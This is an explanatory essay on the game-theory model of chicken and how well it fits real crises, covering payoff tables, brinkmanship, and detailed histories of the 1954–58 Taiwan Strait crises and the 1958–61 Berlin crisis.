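# How rivals actually play chicken: evidence from crises and experiments since 1954

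## The game of chicken and how its outcomes can be observed

Chicken is a model of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers steer straight at each other. Whoever turns away first looks like a coward, whoever keeps going wins, and if neither turns they may both die. Political scientists use the model for crises in which each government wants the other to give way and neither wants the war that would follow if nobody did. The standard examples are the Cold War crises over the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, Berlin, and the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some people now compare the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence to chicken, although that competition stretches over years, while a crisis usually depends on a few decisions made in days or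 weeks.

A side swerves if it gives up the contested demand or action before disaster, and holds firm if it sticks to that demand or action despite the risk of disaster. The crash, the outcome both sides most want to avoid, is war in a crisis and the lowest payoffs in an experiment.

### The payoff table

Each side can swerve or hold firm, so there are four possible outcomes. Game theorists write T for the payoff to a side that holds firm while the other swerves, R for each side's payoff if both swerve, S for the payoff to a side that swerves alone, and P for each side's payoff if both hold firm and crash. The game is chicken when T > R > S > P. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

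| | B swerves | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | R, R | S, T |
| **A holds firm** | T, S | P, P |

The order of the two lowest payoffs matters most. In the prisoner's dilemma, P is higher than S, so each side does best to hold firm whatever the other does. Chicken reverses that order, so a side that knew its rival would hold firm would rather swerve.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two in which one side yields. In one, A holds firm and B swerves. B gets S by swerving and would get only P by holding firm, while A gets T by holding firm and would get only R by swerving. In the other, A swerves and B holds firm. The payoffs in the table don't favour either equilibrium. Rivals often use public pledges and troop movements to try to settle which one occurs. If each side acts on the equilibrium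 it prefers, both hold firm and they crash.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side holds firm with some probability p. Suppose B does so. A can then expect pP + (1 − p)T from holding firm and pS + (1 − p)R from swerving. A has no reason to prefer either choice only when the two amounts are equal, and setting them equal gives

p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

T − R is what a side gains by holding firm against a rival that swerves, and S − P is what it loses by holding firm against one that also holds firm. With T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10, p is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Making the crash ten times worse, with P = −100, cuts p to 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent.

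| | P = −10 | P = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each side holds firm | 10% | 1% |
| Both hold firm (crash) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Exactly one swerves | 18% | 1.98% |
| Both swerve | 81% | 98.01% |

In the game, making a crash ten times worse makes it a hundred times rarer, so even the expected damage falls. This is a simple version of the argument that nuclear weapons make rivals careful. If it is right, rivals should swerve more often when a crash would be worse, which crises and experiments can test.

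The prediction applies only to the mixed equilibrium. When both sides already know who will yield, they avoid a crash whether its payoff is −10 or −100. Cabinets presumably don't choose at random, so the mixed equilibrium makes more sense as a description of many encounters in which, say, one side in ten holds firm and its rival cannot tell beforehand which kind it faces. Even then, how often A holds firm depends on B's payoffs, because A's mixture has to leave B indifferent between holding firm and yielding. If a crash became worse for B alone, A would hold firm less often and B would behave as before, which is hard to believe of real governments.

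The same formula is easier to accept as a threshold for belief. With a crash at −10, holding firm is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold firm is below 10 percent. How well each side does therefore depends on how accurately it judges the other. A government that puts that chance at 5 percent when it is really 30 percent will hold firm, with an expected payoff of −2.3, compared with −0.3 for swerving.

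### Time, resolve and shared risk

In the table, both sides choose once and simultaneously. Real crises unfold in sequence, which should make them safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) pointed out in *War and Misperception* that either side can still back down at the last minute as long as it keeps its freedom of action. If both governments keep control of their own forces, a chicken-like confrontation ends in war only when at least one has irrevocably committed itself because of a mistaken belief about the other. But commitment is also the standard way to win, because when one side visibly cannot retreat, only its rival can back down to avoid war.

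A rival may miss a warning. Before the Spanish-American War, President McKinley gave a speech that he thought strongly warned Spain to make major concessions over Cuba or face American intervention. Jervis recounts that the Spanish were worried about American aid to Cuban rebels, so they read the speech for that and passed quickly over the paragraphs McKinley considered vital. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) see some indication that international crises are most prone to escalation in their early stages, partly because neither side is yet clear about the other's red lines.

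Payoffs also change during a crisis. In 1953, American intelligence analysts estimated how the Communist powers would react to military pressure for an armistice in Korea. They thought Moscow and Beijing would probably settle if faced beforehand with a clear choice between concessions and heavy losses. Once the pressure had begun, settling would be much harder because their prestige would be at stake. In the terms of the table, S would drop. Jervis also cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that most people prefer a sure gain of $10 to a 20 percent chance of $55, but would rather run a 20 percent chance of losing $55 than accept a sure loss of $10. A leader who sees swerving as a certain loss may therefore take more risk than the expected payoffs justify, and in a crisis both leaders can easily feel that they are the one losing.

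A side's resolve is how much harm and risk it will bear rather than swerve. Neither side can observe the other's resolve directly, and brinkmanship is a way to test it. A plain threat to choose mutual destruction is hard to believe, because no sane government would prefer that to retreating. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. Instead of threatening to start a war, a government can take a step that might slip out of both sides' control, such as a blockade or an alert, so that the danger puts pressure on the rival to back down.

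Suppose a side under such pressure would gain 1 if it held out safely, lose 1 if it swerved, and lose 10 in a crash. If holding out carries a risk r of a crash, it is worth (1 − r) − 10r, or 1 − 11r, on average. The side should therefore swerve once r passes 2/11, about 18 percent. If it would lose 100 in a crash, the threshold falls to 2/101, about 2 percent. So the worse the disaster, the smaller the risk a government needs to create to make its rival swerve. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who base a model of brinkmanship on the Cuban crisis, explain why a strategist should also prefer the smallest threat that will work. If threats always succeeded, they would never have to be carried out, and there would be no apparent reason to limit their size. But threats can fail and accidents can happen, so a larger threat risks more harm.

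The side applying the pressure runs the same risk, and the risk can grow by itself. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, by the political scientist Peter Schram, presents a formal model in which a longer conventional war has more chances to turn nuclear by accident. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, writing on the psychology of brinkmanship, argue that part of the chance comes from leaders themselves, who differ in risk tolerance and emotional control. These accounts all assume that wars can begin without anyone deciding to begin them. *Policy Roundtable II-5*, an exchange on the Robert Jervis International Security Studies Forum (RJISSF), notes how much strategic thinking rests on that assumption and reports the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning against treating it in the abstract. Whether leaders lost control, or nearly did, has to be examined in particular crises.

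### Four kinds of ending

Real crises rarely fit neatly into one cell of the table. Capitulation, in which one side concedes the main point and gets little in return, corresponds to the cells where only one side swerves, and war corresponds to the crash. The cell where both swerve covers two quite different outcomes. In a compromise, both sides give up part of what they demanded, openly or in secret. In a stalemate, the confrontation fades but the dispute stays unsettled, so the same rivals may confront each other again in a few years.

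Researchers who record only success and failure lose these distinctions. In *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, Danilovic (2001) compiled a new set of deterrence cases from 1895 to 1985 and added compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. Even with better categories, researchers can mistake a compromise for a capitulation if one side's concession was secret and the archives are still closed.

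### Threats that nobody believed and threats that provoked

If a worse crash should make rivals more likely to swerve, crises that escalate need explaining. Jervis offered two explanations, both based on misperception. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight. It does not believe their threats, and it sees their offers of compromise as weakness. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, two states that could have settled their differences each see the other as a menace. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and these threats confirm the other's fears.

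The two theories lead to opposite policies, either threatening more clearly or threatening less and conciliating. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as a choice between sticks and carrots in which one will often work while the other makes things worse. Jervis thought the dispute was less about theories than about what a particular rival wants, which governments find very hard to establish. He judged that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He cites Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who was confident that the Chinese would see no threat in American troops moving towards the Yalu River in 1950, but China entered the Korean War.

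Rising tension does not prove that there is a spiral. Through the 1930s the United States and Japan answered each other with increasingly harsh measures, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and Pearl Harbor. Jervis argues that the exchange mostly revealed an existing conflict: Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than let Japan have it. If so, yielding (S) had become worse than war (P) for both, and they were no longer playing chicken. Leaders also stop playing chicken if they become convinced that war is coming anyway, since they then choose between striking first and being struck.

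Rex Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, tried to test the two models on 475 international crises since 1918. Trained people and a language model went through written summaries of each crisis sentence by sentence, coding what every actor did. A statistical model then predicted how many steps of the story remained, given how recently each of 140 behaviours and details had occurred. They counted a behaviour as escalatory if it predicted more remaining steps. Ultimatums, broken-off negotiations and mobilisations did, which counts against the idea that a show of resolve ends a crisis quickly. But battles, retreats and large gains of territory predicted an early end, which does not look like a spiral. They concluded that the data support neither model in its classic form and fit better with theories of war as bargaining, in which fighting shows both sides who would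 win.

That result is less damaging to the two models than it sounds, because the study measures a crisis's length in sentences of narrative, not in days. A crisis that ends because one army has overrun another also counts as short, though in chicken that outcome is the crash. Douglass and colleagues claim only correlation, and they note that mediation may appear to end crises partly because the summaries tend to describe it last.

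### What cases, datasets and experiments can show

Detailed case studies are the only way to see what leaders believed when they chose, and whether a concession was made in secret. Their main weakness is hindsight. Someone who thinks a rival will back down nine times out of ten is not proved wrong when the rival holds firm once, but a historian studying a single case sees only that one outcome. Jervis notes that intentions can be impossible to determine even with all the records open, and scholars still cannot be sure how the participants could have avoided the First World War. A narrow choice of cases also causes problems. *Selection Bias in Qualitative Research* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) gives the example of studying only serious deterrence crises that stopped short of all-out war, and it is hard to tell from those crises alone what prevented it.

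Datasets cover many crises in the same categories, so they can give base rates, meaning the share of past cases that ended in each way. But Beardsley and Wilkenfeld note that general deterrence has already failed when a crisis erupts, so the datasets omit rivals who were deterred from starting one. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) showed that this omission biases the sample as well as shrinking it. A state will challenge an irresolute defender even when it cares little about the stakes, but it will challenge a resolute one only if it cares a lot about them. Among the crises that occur, the most credible threats therefore face the most determined challengers and fail more often. Excluding cases with weak threats should thus make deterrence look less effective. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein in essence did this with a list compiled by their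 colleagues Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. Signorino (2002) argues that researchers do not avoid the bias by limiting their conclusions to the crises in the sample. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that if uncertainty turns crises into wars, data may help predict crises but do little better than chance at predicting which of them become wars.

In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs, assigns players at random and can make the crash worse without changing anything else. Experiments are the most direct test of the prediction, and researchers have used them since the 1960s to count how often players hold firm. But the players risk only points or modest sums of money. In theory the small stakes should not matter, because p depends only on the ratio of the losses to the gains, and a game for pennies can reproduce any ratio. Researchers cannot test in a laboratory whether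 people facing the destruction of their country respond to ratios in the same way.

The surviving record of nuclear crises may also make brinkmanship look safer than it was, because no one could have written the history of an all-out nuclear war in the usual way. If each of ten crises carried a 10 percent chance of ending the world, the world would survive all ten about 35 percent of the time. At 1 percent each, it would survive about 90 percent of the time. Survivors in either case would see the same record of ten crises and no nuclear war, and philosophers disagree about how far they may treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

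Most international crises carry no risk of killing everyone who could record them, and conventional wars leave many survivors who can. Near misses also leave evidence. Dixit and colleagues' figures for the Cuban missile crisis put the outcome very close to the brink. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that this kind of selection did not seem to have distorted the historical record much, but that only a handful of papers had looked into it. The online essay *Nuclear war anthropics* reproduces the passage.

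## The Taiwan Strait, 1954–1958

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and moved to Taiwan, but its troops kept several small islands just off the mainland. The most important was Quemoy (now usually called Jinmen or Kinmen), about 2 km from the Chinese coast. Matsu and the Dachens lay further north. Mao Zedong's government shelled Quemoy in 1954 and again, much more heavily, in 1958. Both times President Eisenhower had to decide whether to risk war with China, and perhaps with the Soviet Union, over islands that his Joint Chiefs of Staff did not consider necessary for defending Taiwan. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I*, Kulacki (2020) quotes Schelling calling this "the only time the United States really might have used nuclear weapons" since 1945.

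### From the first shells to Bandung

In the summer of 1954 the American delegation at the Geneva Conference on Korea and Indochina refused to hold substantive talks with China's premier, Zhou Enlai. Chiang Kai-shek's forces were raiding the Chinese coast from the offshore islands with American help, and Washington was considering a defence treaty with him. Mao wanted to stop the raids, put Taiwan on the international agenda and force the Americans to negotiate. His commanders also planned to seize the islands, starting with the small, exposed ones in the north. On 3 September they opened fire on Quemoy, although it was not the first island they planned to take.

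Eisenhower wanted to preserve Chiang's government without a war. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the situation "a horrible dilemma", because Chiang had put his best troops on the islands and refused to remove them. Eisenhower and Dulles tried to take the matter to the United Nations, but Chiang and Mao both rejected the idea. In December the United States signed the treaty with Chiang, so the shelling failed to prevent the alliance Beijing feared.

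On 10 January 1955 Chinese aircraft and ships attacked the Dachens. Eisenhower would not fight for the islands and pressed Chiang to evacuate them, promising in return to help defend Quemoy and Matsu. At the end of January Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised him to use American forces to protect Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and related positions. It did not name Quemoy or Matsu, so Beijing could not tell whether the United States would fight for them. Chiang's troops left the Dachens in February, after Eisenhower had asked Moscow to get the Chinese to hold their fire.

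*Strait Rituals* (Pang 2019), a history based on archives in Taipei, Beijing and the United States, finds that within a week of the first shells Washington had correctly judged China's aims to be limited. American officials then became more alarmed, and by February Dulles was telling Eisenhower that China was preparing to attack Taiwan itself. In early March he told a senior senator that the United States could not defend Quemoy and Matsu without atomic weapons, because the Chinese would rebuild airfields and gun positions faster than conventional bombs could destroy them. Within days he said on the radio that precise new weapons could destroy military targets without endangering civilians. On 17 March Vice President Nixon said that American forces would use tactical atomic explosives against any aggressor in the Pacific. The Joint Chiefs chose targets along the southern Chinese coast, and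 American leaders expected an assault on the islands in late April.

In private, Dulles took a grimmer view of nuclear weapons. By early April he was warning in a policy memo of heavy civilian casualties from fallout, which in some winds might reach Quemoy and even Taiwan.

China was not about to launch the assault that these plans were meant to defeat. On 5 March, before Dulles's broadcast, Mao had written to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that preparations to take Quemoy and Matsu could last three or four years. Even then, the decision would depend on where American forces were, and he would not attack Taiwan while they remained there. He wanted the tension to continue because it divided the United States from its European allies and put more pressure on Washington to negotiate.

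In April Zhou told a conference of Asian and African states at Bandung, in Indonesia, that China did not want war with the United States and was willing to settle disputes peacefully. Some of Dulles's aides dismissed the offer, but he and Eisenhower took it up, and ambassadors from the two countries began meeting in Geneva in August. Eisenhower had also sent envoys to persuade Chiang to leave Quemoy and Matsu. Chiang refused, saying that if he withdrew "even a child would not believe" that America would help him hold Taiwan.

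Chiang gave up the Dachens because the United States would not fight for them. The wider crisis ended in stalemate. The United States dropped its refusal to negotiate directly with Beijing, and China let the fighting subside, but neither changed its position on Taiwan. Chiang kept Quemoy and Matsu, the two island groups that mattered most.

The ambassadors came close to a joint statement renouncing force. They could not agree on an American demand to include a right of self-defence around Taiwan, because Beijing thought that accepting it would concede that its quarrel with Chiang was not a domestic matter. In January 1956, *Life* magazine published an interview in which Dulles claimed that nuclear threats had stopped the Chinese in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait. China's negotiator denounced this as blackmail, and the talks never again made as much progress. Even if Beijing had yielded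 to the threats, Dulles's public claim made it harder for Beijing to yield again without humiliation.

### The blockade of 1958

By 1958 Chiang had about 100,000 troops on Quemoy, nearly a third of his forces, according to TIME's *Rival Governments Face Off in the Strait*. The Geneva talks had lapsed after Washington sent a more junior negotiator. In mid-July American marines landed in Lebanon, and Mao saw a chance to act while the Americans were busy elsewhere. On 23 August his artillery began shelling Quemoy to cut off its supplies.

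Wu Lengxi, who ran China's state news agency, attended many of the Politburo meetings that followed and describes them in *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen*. Mao said the main purpose of the shelling was to test the Americans, whose treaty with Chiang left it unclear whether they had to defend the islands. He hoped to get Chiang's garrison out, and he thought the Americans feared war and would probably not fight for Quemoy. Pang adds that Mao was impatient with Soviet caution towards the West and used the crisis to mobilise people for the Great Leap Forward, his disastrous campaign to transform the economy.

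Dulles now thought that an attack on the islands would amount to an attack on Taiwan. Eisenhower doubted it, and told his advisers that the islands had no strategic value and that the only reason to help hold them was to keep up Nationalist morale. He still sent a large fleet, and American warships began escorting Chiang's supply ships towards Quemoy.

The escorts meant that either side could start a war by accident. Mao ordered his gunners to hit only Nationalist vessels. When one convoy reached Quemoy's harbour, the gunners opened fire, the American ships turned away without shooting back, and the Nationalist ships took heavy losses. Despite this caution on both sides, a shell hitting an American destroyer could have started a war. Mao later told Wu that both governments had practised brinkmanship and that neither had crossed the line.

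Dulles also signalled on 4 September that he was open to negotiation. Zhou accepted two days later, and ambassadors met in Warsaw from 15 September. By the end of the month the convoys were getting through and the blockade had failed. On 6 October China suspended the shelling for a week on condition that the American escorts stopped, and two days later Washington announced that they had. On 25 October Beijing declared that it would not fire on Quemoy's harbours, airfield and beaches on even-numbered days. Mao admitted that this sounded like a joke in military terms, but it let him stop trying to starve the garrison without accepting a ceasefire. Periodic shelling continued until 1979.

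By then Mao had decided that he wanted Chiang to stay on Quemoy and Matsu. A withdrawal would put more distance between Chiang's forces and the mainland, and Mao suspected the Americans of wanting to make Taiwan's separation permanent. If Chiang's troops stayed, Mao could create tension whenever it suited him. The argument makes sense, but it also let him present a failed blockade as policy, and in Wu's account he made it only after the convoys had begun to succeed.

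This crisis too ended in stalemate. China gave up the blockade, and the United States gave up the escorts and pressed Chiang to renounce an invasion of the mainland. These were real concessions, so the ending looks partly like a compromise. But China still claimed Taiwan, the United States still protected it and Chiang still held the islands. The dispute led to another crisis in 1995–96.

### How close American commanders came to nuclear war

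*The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* (Halperin 1966) is the fullest account of American planning in 1958. Morton Halperin wrote the secret 691-page study for the Pentagon through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, using classified files and interviews with most of the leading decision-makers. The government's public version left out the passages on nuclear weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, copied the full text in 1971 and put it online in 2017, but it attracted wide notice only when he took it to the *New York Times* in 2021.

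History News Network's *Risk of Nuclear War Over Taiwan in 1958 Said to Be Greater* reports that the censored pages describe military leaders pushing for a nuclear first strike on China and accepting that the Soviet Union might retaliate and millions might die. CBS News' *U.S. considered nuclear strike on China in 1958 over Taiwan crisis* reports that the planners thought protecting Taiwan justified that risk. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed to begin by dropping bombs of 7 to 10 kilotons on five coastal airbases. If China fought on, he expected strikes as far north as Shanghai, followed by nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and perhaps Okinawa.

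Eisenhower insisted on using conventional weapons first and reserved the nuclear decision for himself. At the end of August, officials took a reference to atomic strikes out of the orders to American forces in Taiwan. But those forces had trained and equipped themselves for nuclear war. In an interview with the National Security Archive (2021), Halperin said the Joint Chiefs kept reminding Eisenhower that American forces could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons. An invasion of Quemoy would therefore have forced him to choose very quickly between using nuclear weapons and losing the battle.

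Halperin concluded in 1966 that the United States had come "fairly close" to using tactical nuclear weapons. In 2021 he said that only China's decision to reduce the bombardment and not invade had prevented a nuclear war. Kulacki instead places the greatest danger in the spring of 1955, before Eisenhower understood what the crisis was about, and argues that Eisenhower withdrew the nuclear preparations in 1958.

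Halperin's evidence is very good on what American commanders expected to do if China invaded, but it cannot establish what Eisenhower would have decided. It is even weaker on how likely an invasion was, because Halperin's only sources on Beijing's side were Communist newspapers and broadcasts and American intelligence reports.

### Chiang's hostage and Khrushchev's letters

Chiang raised the stakes for Washington by adding troops on Quemoy. Each extra division made the island's loss more damaging to his government, which made it harder for Eisenhower to back down. An American admiral told the president that Chiang had deliberately made Taiwan a hostage, and Eisenhower complained of pressure to get the United States involved. Vice Admiral Roland Smoot, who commanded American forces in Taiwan, concluded afterwards that resupply had never really been a problem. He thought the Nationalists had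 used the shelling to draw the Americans into the return to the mainland that they hoped for.

Still, Chiang could not make the United States fight on his terms. Eisenhower considered offering him landing craft for up to 20,000 troops if he withdrew most of his garrison from the islands. In October Dulles flew to Taipei, where Chiang asked whether tactical nuclear weapons could silence the Chinese guns. Dulles told him that any weapon that could would have the power of the Hiroshima bomb and kill millions. He had given the American public a very different account in 1955. Chiang then declared that he would rely mainly on political means, not force, to recover the mainland, but he kept his garrison on the islands. He gave up little by this declaration, since he was planning an invasion again by 1961.

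China risked war without consulting the Soviet Union, its ally. When Khrushchev visited Beijing in early August 1958, Mao did not tell him about the coming bombardment. Khrushchev later sent his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to find out what was happening. On 6 September, Mao and Zhou told Gromyko that they did not intend to take Taiwan. Zhou said the next day that China would not expect Soviet help if the Americans used only tactical nuclear weapons, but that the Soviet Union should strike back if they used larger ones and threatened to widen the war.

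Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower on 7 September that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union, and made the nuclear threat explicit on 19 September. Zhou had already accepted negotiations before the first letter, and the Warsaw talks had begun before the second, so Khrushchev had good reason to think he would not have to provide the support he was promising. The letters probably changed little in Washington, where officials already assumed that the Communist bloc would answer a nuclear attack in kind. In June 1959 Moscow cancelled its help with China's atomic programme, partly because of Mao's conduct in the Strait.

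### Did nuclear threats make Beijing swerve?

Dulles thought so, and contemporaries had reasons to agree. In 1958, Beijing radio announced that the coming assault on the islands would be a prelude to the conquest of Taiwan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Meaning of the Taiwan Strait Crisis*. The assault never came, and an article from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that a quick display of American resolve and forces kept China to the first stage of a larger plan.

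Chinese sources make it hard to argue that nuclear threats deterred China in 1955. Mao had already told Khrushchev that he was not planning a spring invasion, so Dulles cannot have deterred him from one. The Chinese kept shelling Quemoy after the threats, and the threats alarmed American allies, which served Mao's aim of getting Washington to negotiate. Kulacki, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that advocates arms control, concludes that the threats were neither necessary nor effective. Pang also sees both bombardments as limited probes, and the chapter *Mao Zedong and the Taiwan Strait Crises* argues that Mao never intended to invade in either crisis.

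It is too strong to say that Mao never intended to land on Quemoy in 1958. That September he told a conference in Beijing that he did not plan an immediate landing but "would land if circumstances allowed". This depended mostly on whether the Americans would fight. Later that month, he told Wu he had not landed because of American forces, citing six aircraft carriers and forty destroyers and calling America a "real tiger" as well as a paper one. Even in the letter of March 1955, the decision to attack depended on American forces. Mao also had a motive to sound cautious when writing to a nervous ally whose aid he needed, and Wu published his account of the meetings decades later.

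American military power therefore probably discouraged an attempt on Quemoy, but it is much less clear that nuclear threats added to the effect of the ships and aircraft. Eisenhower publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons in 1955 but not in 1958, and China did not land on Quemoy in either year. This comparison cannot settle the matter, because the weapons were in the region both times and newspapers openly discussed their use. Mao said in October 1958 that China had only "hand grenades" and should not use them against a country with atomic bombs. He does not seem to have ignored the danger, even if he was not planning to invade Taiwan.

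The two governments in effect had different aims. The Americans were trying to deter Mao from attacking Taiwan, while he was trying to find out whether they would give up Quemoy. When he did not attack Taiwan, Dulles could believe that his threats had worked, and Mao that he had faced down a nuclear power.

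## Berlin, 1958–1961

In October 1958, as the fighting over Quemoy died down, Dulles compared America's commitment to Taiwan with its commitment to Berlin. Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, took this as a warning that the West would turn to Berlin once the Far East was quiet. A few weeks later Khrushchev, not the West, started a crisis there.

Berlin lay more than a hundred miles inside the Soviet bloc. The United States, Britain and France held West Berlin and reached it by roads, railways and air corridors across East Germany. When Stalin closed the land routes in 1948–49, they supplied the city by air. George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, explain that the Western garrisons could not defend West Berlin but were just large enough that the Soviets would have to attack openly and on a large scale to take it quickly. East Germans also left their country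 through West Berlin, and by the autumn of 1958 some 10,000 were arriving there every month.

### The six-month ultimatum

On 10 November 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would hand its control functions in Berlin to East Germany, which would force Western governments to deal with a state they did not recognise. The same day he told Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, "War will not result from it," according to the Polish minutes translated in Selvage's *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*. His reasons were that Soviet missiles could now reach the United States and that a few bombs would be enough for West Germany, Britain and France. He also thought that Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, feared the Germans too much to support them actively, but France took the hardest line of the Western powers.

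Khrushchev told Gomułka that he did not plan to approach the Western governments at all, but by 27 November he had changed his mind. In notes sent that day, Moscow proposed talks on turning West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". If the talks produced no adequate agreement within six months, East Germany would take control of the access routes. But the notes also left Khrushchev a way to let the deadline pass, because another passage implied that the six months might only be a limit for starting negotiations. He said as much privately two days later, and his deputy Anastas Mikoyan repeated it publicly in January.

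George and Smoke describe the argument behind the threat. If East Germany closed the routes, the West would have to accept the loss or try to reopen them by force. Soviet troops would defeat any such attempt, leaving the West to choose between losing Berlin and using nuclear weapons. Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, so the West could not sensibly use them. The "free city" proposal was meant to let Western governments leave without humiliation.

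Dulles was planning a way for Khrushchev to back down without humiliation. In a letter to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* (1959), he predicted that the Soviets would keep pressing until they believed the West would fight over Berlin. Even then, he thought, they probably would not postpone their plans without "face-saving camouflage", which a conference could provide.

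A few days later Soviet soldiers stopped five American army trucks on the road to Berlin and held them for 54 hours because the Americans refused an inspection. According to a CIA (1961) chronology, Western plans to free the trucks by force were well advanced when the Soviets released them.

The foreign ministers met in Geneva in May 1959. Moscow withdrew its 27 May deadline, and the date passed without any transfer of the routes. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then offered the West a year, and later 18 months, to reach a settlement, while denying that this was an ultimatum. *Time* still called it one, but the threatened consequences had become much milder. Under a Soviet draft in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the ministers "could resume the consideration" of West Berlin if the two German states had not reached a settlement in the agreed period.

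Gromyko also conceded that the Western powers had a right to keep troops in the city, but he would not discuss access until they agreed to give up that right. George and Smoke note that the West had at one point offered a significant package of concessions in Berlin, under a threat that Khrushchev never carried out. Time's *Out of Breath* left out this movement when it judged that matters stood roughly where they had in November.

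### Camp David, Paris and Vienna

Khrushchev also gained something by letting the ultimatum lapse. In September 1959 he became the first Soviet leader to visit the United States. According to a CIA history, Eisenhower told him at Camp David that America did not want to occupy Berlin forever and agreed that the existing situation should be corrected. Eisenhower had been reluctant to hold a summit under threat, but Time's *After the Visit* reports that with the deadline gone he was ready to attend one if his allies agreed.

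The Paris summit of May 1960 collapsed as soon as it opened because the Soviets had just shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Khrushchev made clear that he would wait for the next president before reopening the Berlin question.

In Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year and end Western rights of access to Berlin. Kennedy replied that Khrushchev was leaving him to choose between accepting the Soviet action and facing a confrontation. Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, cites a State Department analysis of the meeting.

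The first ultimatum had come to nothing, but Kennedy's advisers did not dismiss this one. Trauschweizer's *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie* (2006) quotes their forecast that Khrushchev would probably provoke a crisis that autumn or winter, aiming eventually to expel the Western garrisons. The historian Petr Lunák, whose work Trauschweizer summarises, finds that Khrushchev thought the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had left Kennedy too weak to resist.

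Kennedy answered on 25 July by announcing on television that he would enlarge the army and call up reserves. He also named three things the United States would defend, which the Allied Museum in Berlin calls the "Three Essentials": the Western presence in West Berlin, access to it, and the freedom of its people. None of them concerned movement between East and West Berlin.

### The Wall

The threat to close the routes had worsened the exodus from East Germany, because people hurried to leave while they still could. About 30,000 fled in July 1961. On 13 August East German police and building workers sealed the border between East and West Berlin, and soon began to build a wall.

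Most American officials had expected interference with the routes to West Berlin, and NATO had prepared for that. Trauschweizer says the border closure took the administration by surprise. Some officials, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, thought it might relieve the pressure. "A wall is a hell of a lot better than a war," Kennedy reportedly said. He sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson and 1,500 soldiers to West Berlin to reassure its residents. His generals opposed sending the troops because the city would be indefensible even with them.

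The Wall meant that Khrushchev had much less to lose by swerving. If he had dropped his demands before 13 August, East Germany would have kept losing workers through the open border, perhaps until it collapsed. Afterwards he could leave the Western garrisons where they were. Kennedy did not have to give up anything he had promised to defend, because Western troops could still reach West Berlin and its people were still free. The Wall mainly hurt East Germans, who lost their way out, and families in the divided city.

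Khrushchev had first demanded a treaty and a Western withdrawal, and the West had offered talks and limited concessions, so the Wall was neither side's initial solution. In *Moscow Stonewalled Until 1961*, Harrison (2004) objects to the common view that the Soviets alone were to blame for it, and her work stresses how much Ulbricht's government influenced Khrushchev. The journalist Frederick Kempe extends responsibility to Kennedy, who he says in many respects "wrote the script" for the border closure (*Author Q&A with Frederick Kempe*, Desertcart).

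That is probably an overstatement. Anyone in Moscow who heard Kennedy's July speech could notice what he had not promised to defend, but this does not show that he foresaw a wall or meant to invite one. If he did either, he hid it from most of his own government.

### The missile gap

On 17 October 1961 Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that he would no longer insist on a treaty by the end of the year. He had withdrawn and renewed the original deadline twice before, by Selvage's count, but this time he did not renew it.

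Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made a speech that undercut the argument behind the campaign. Khrushchev had claimed since 1957 that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and many Americans believed him. Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that the administration had known since February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. Later that year, intelligence analysts could find only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all on low alert at a test site. The United States had 185, along with more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, according to The American Prospect (1994).

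Gilpatric said in the speech that, after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric said in a 1986 interview that the speech was aimed partly at the Soviet Union and the trouble over access to Berlin (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*).

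Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but Gilpatric's speech showed him that Kennedy knew too and was willing to say so publicly. This made it harder for Khrushchev to persuade NATO governments that the West could no longer risk a nuclear war over Berlin. But the speech cannot explain why he dropped the deadline, because he had done so before Gilpatric spoke.

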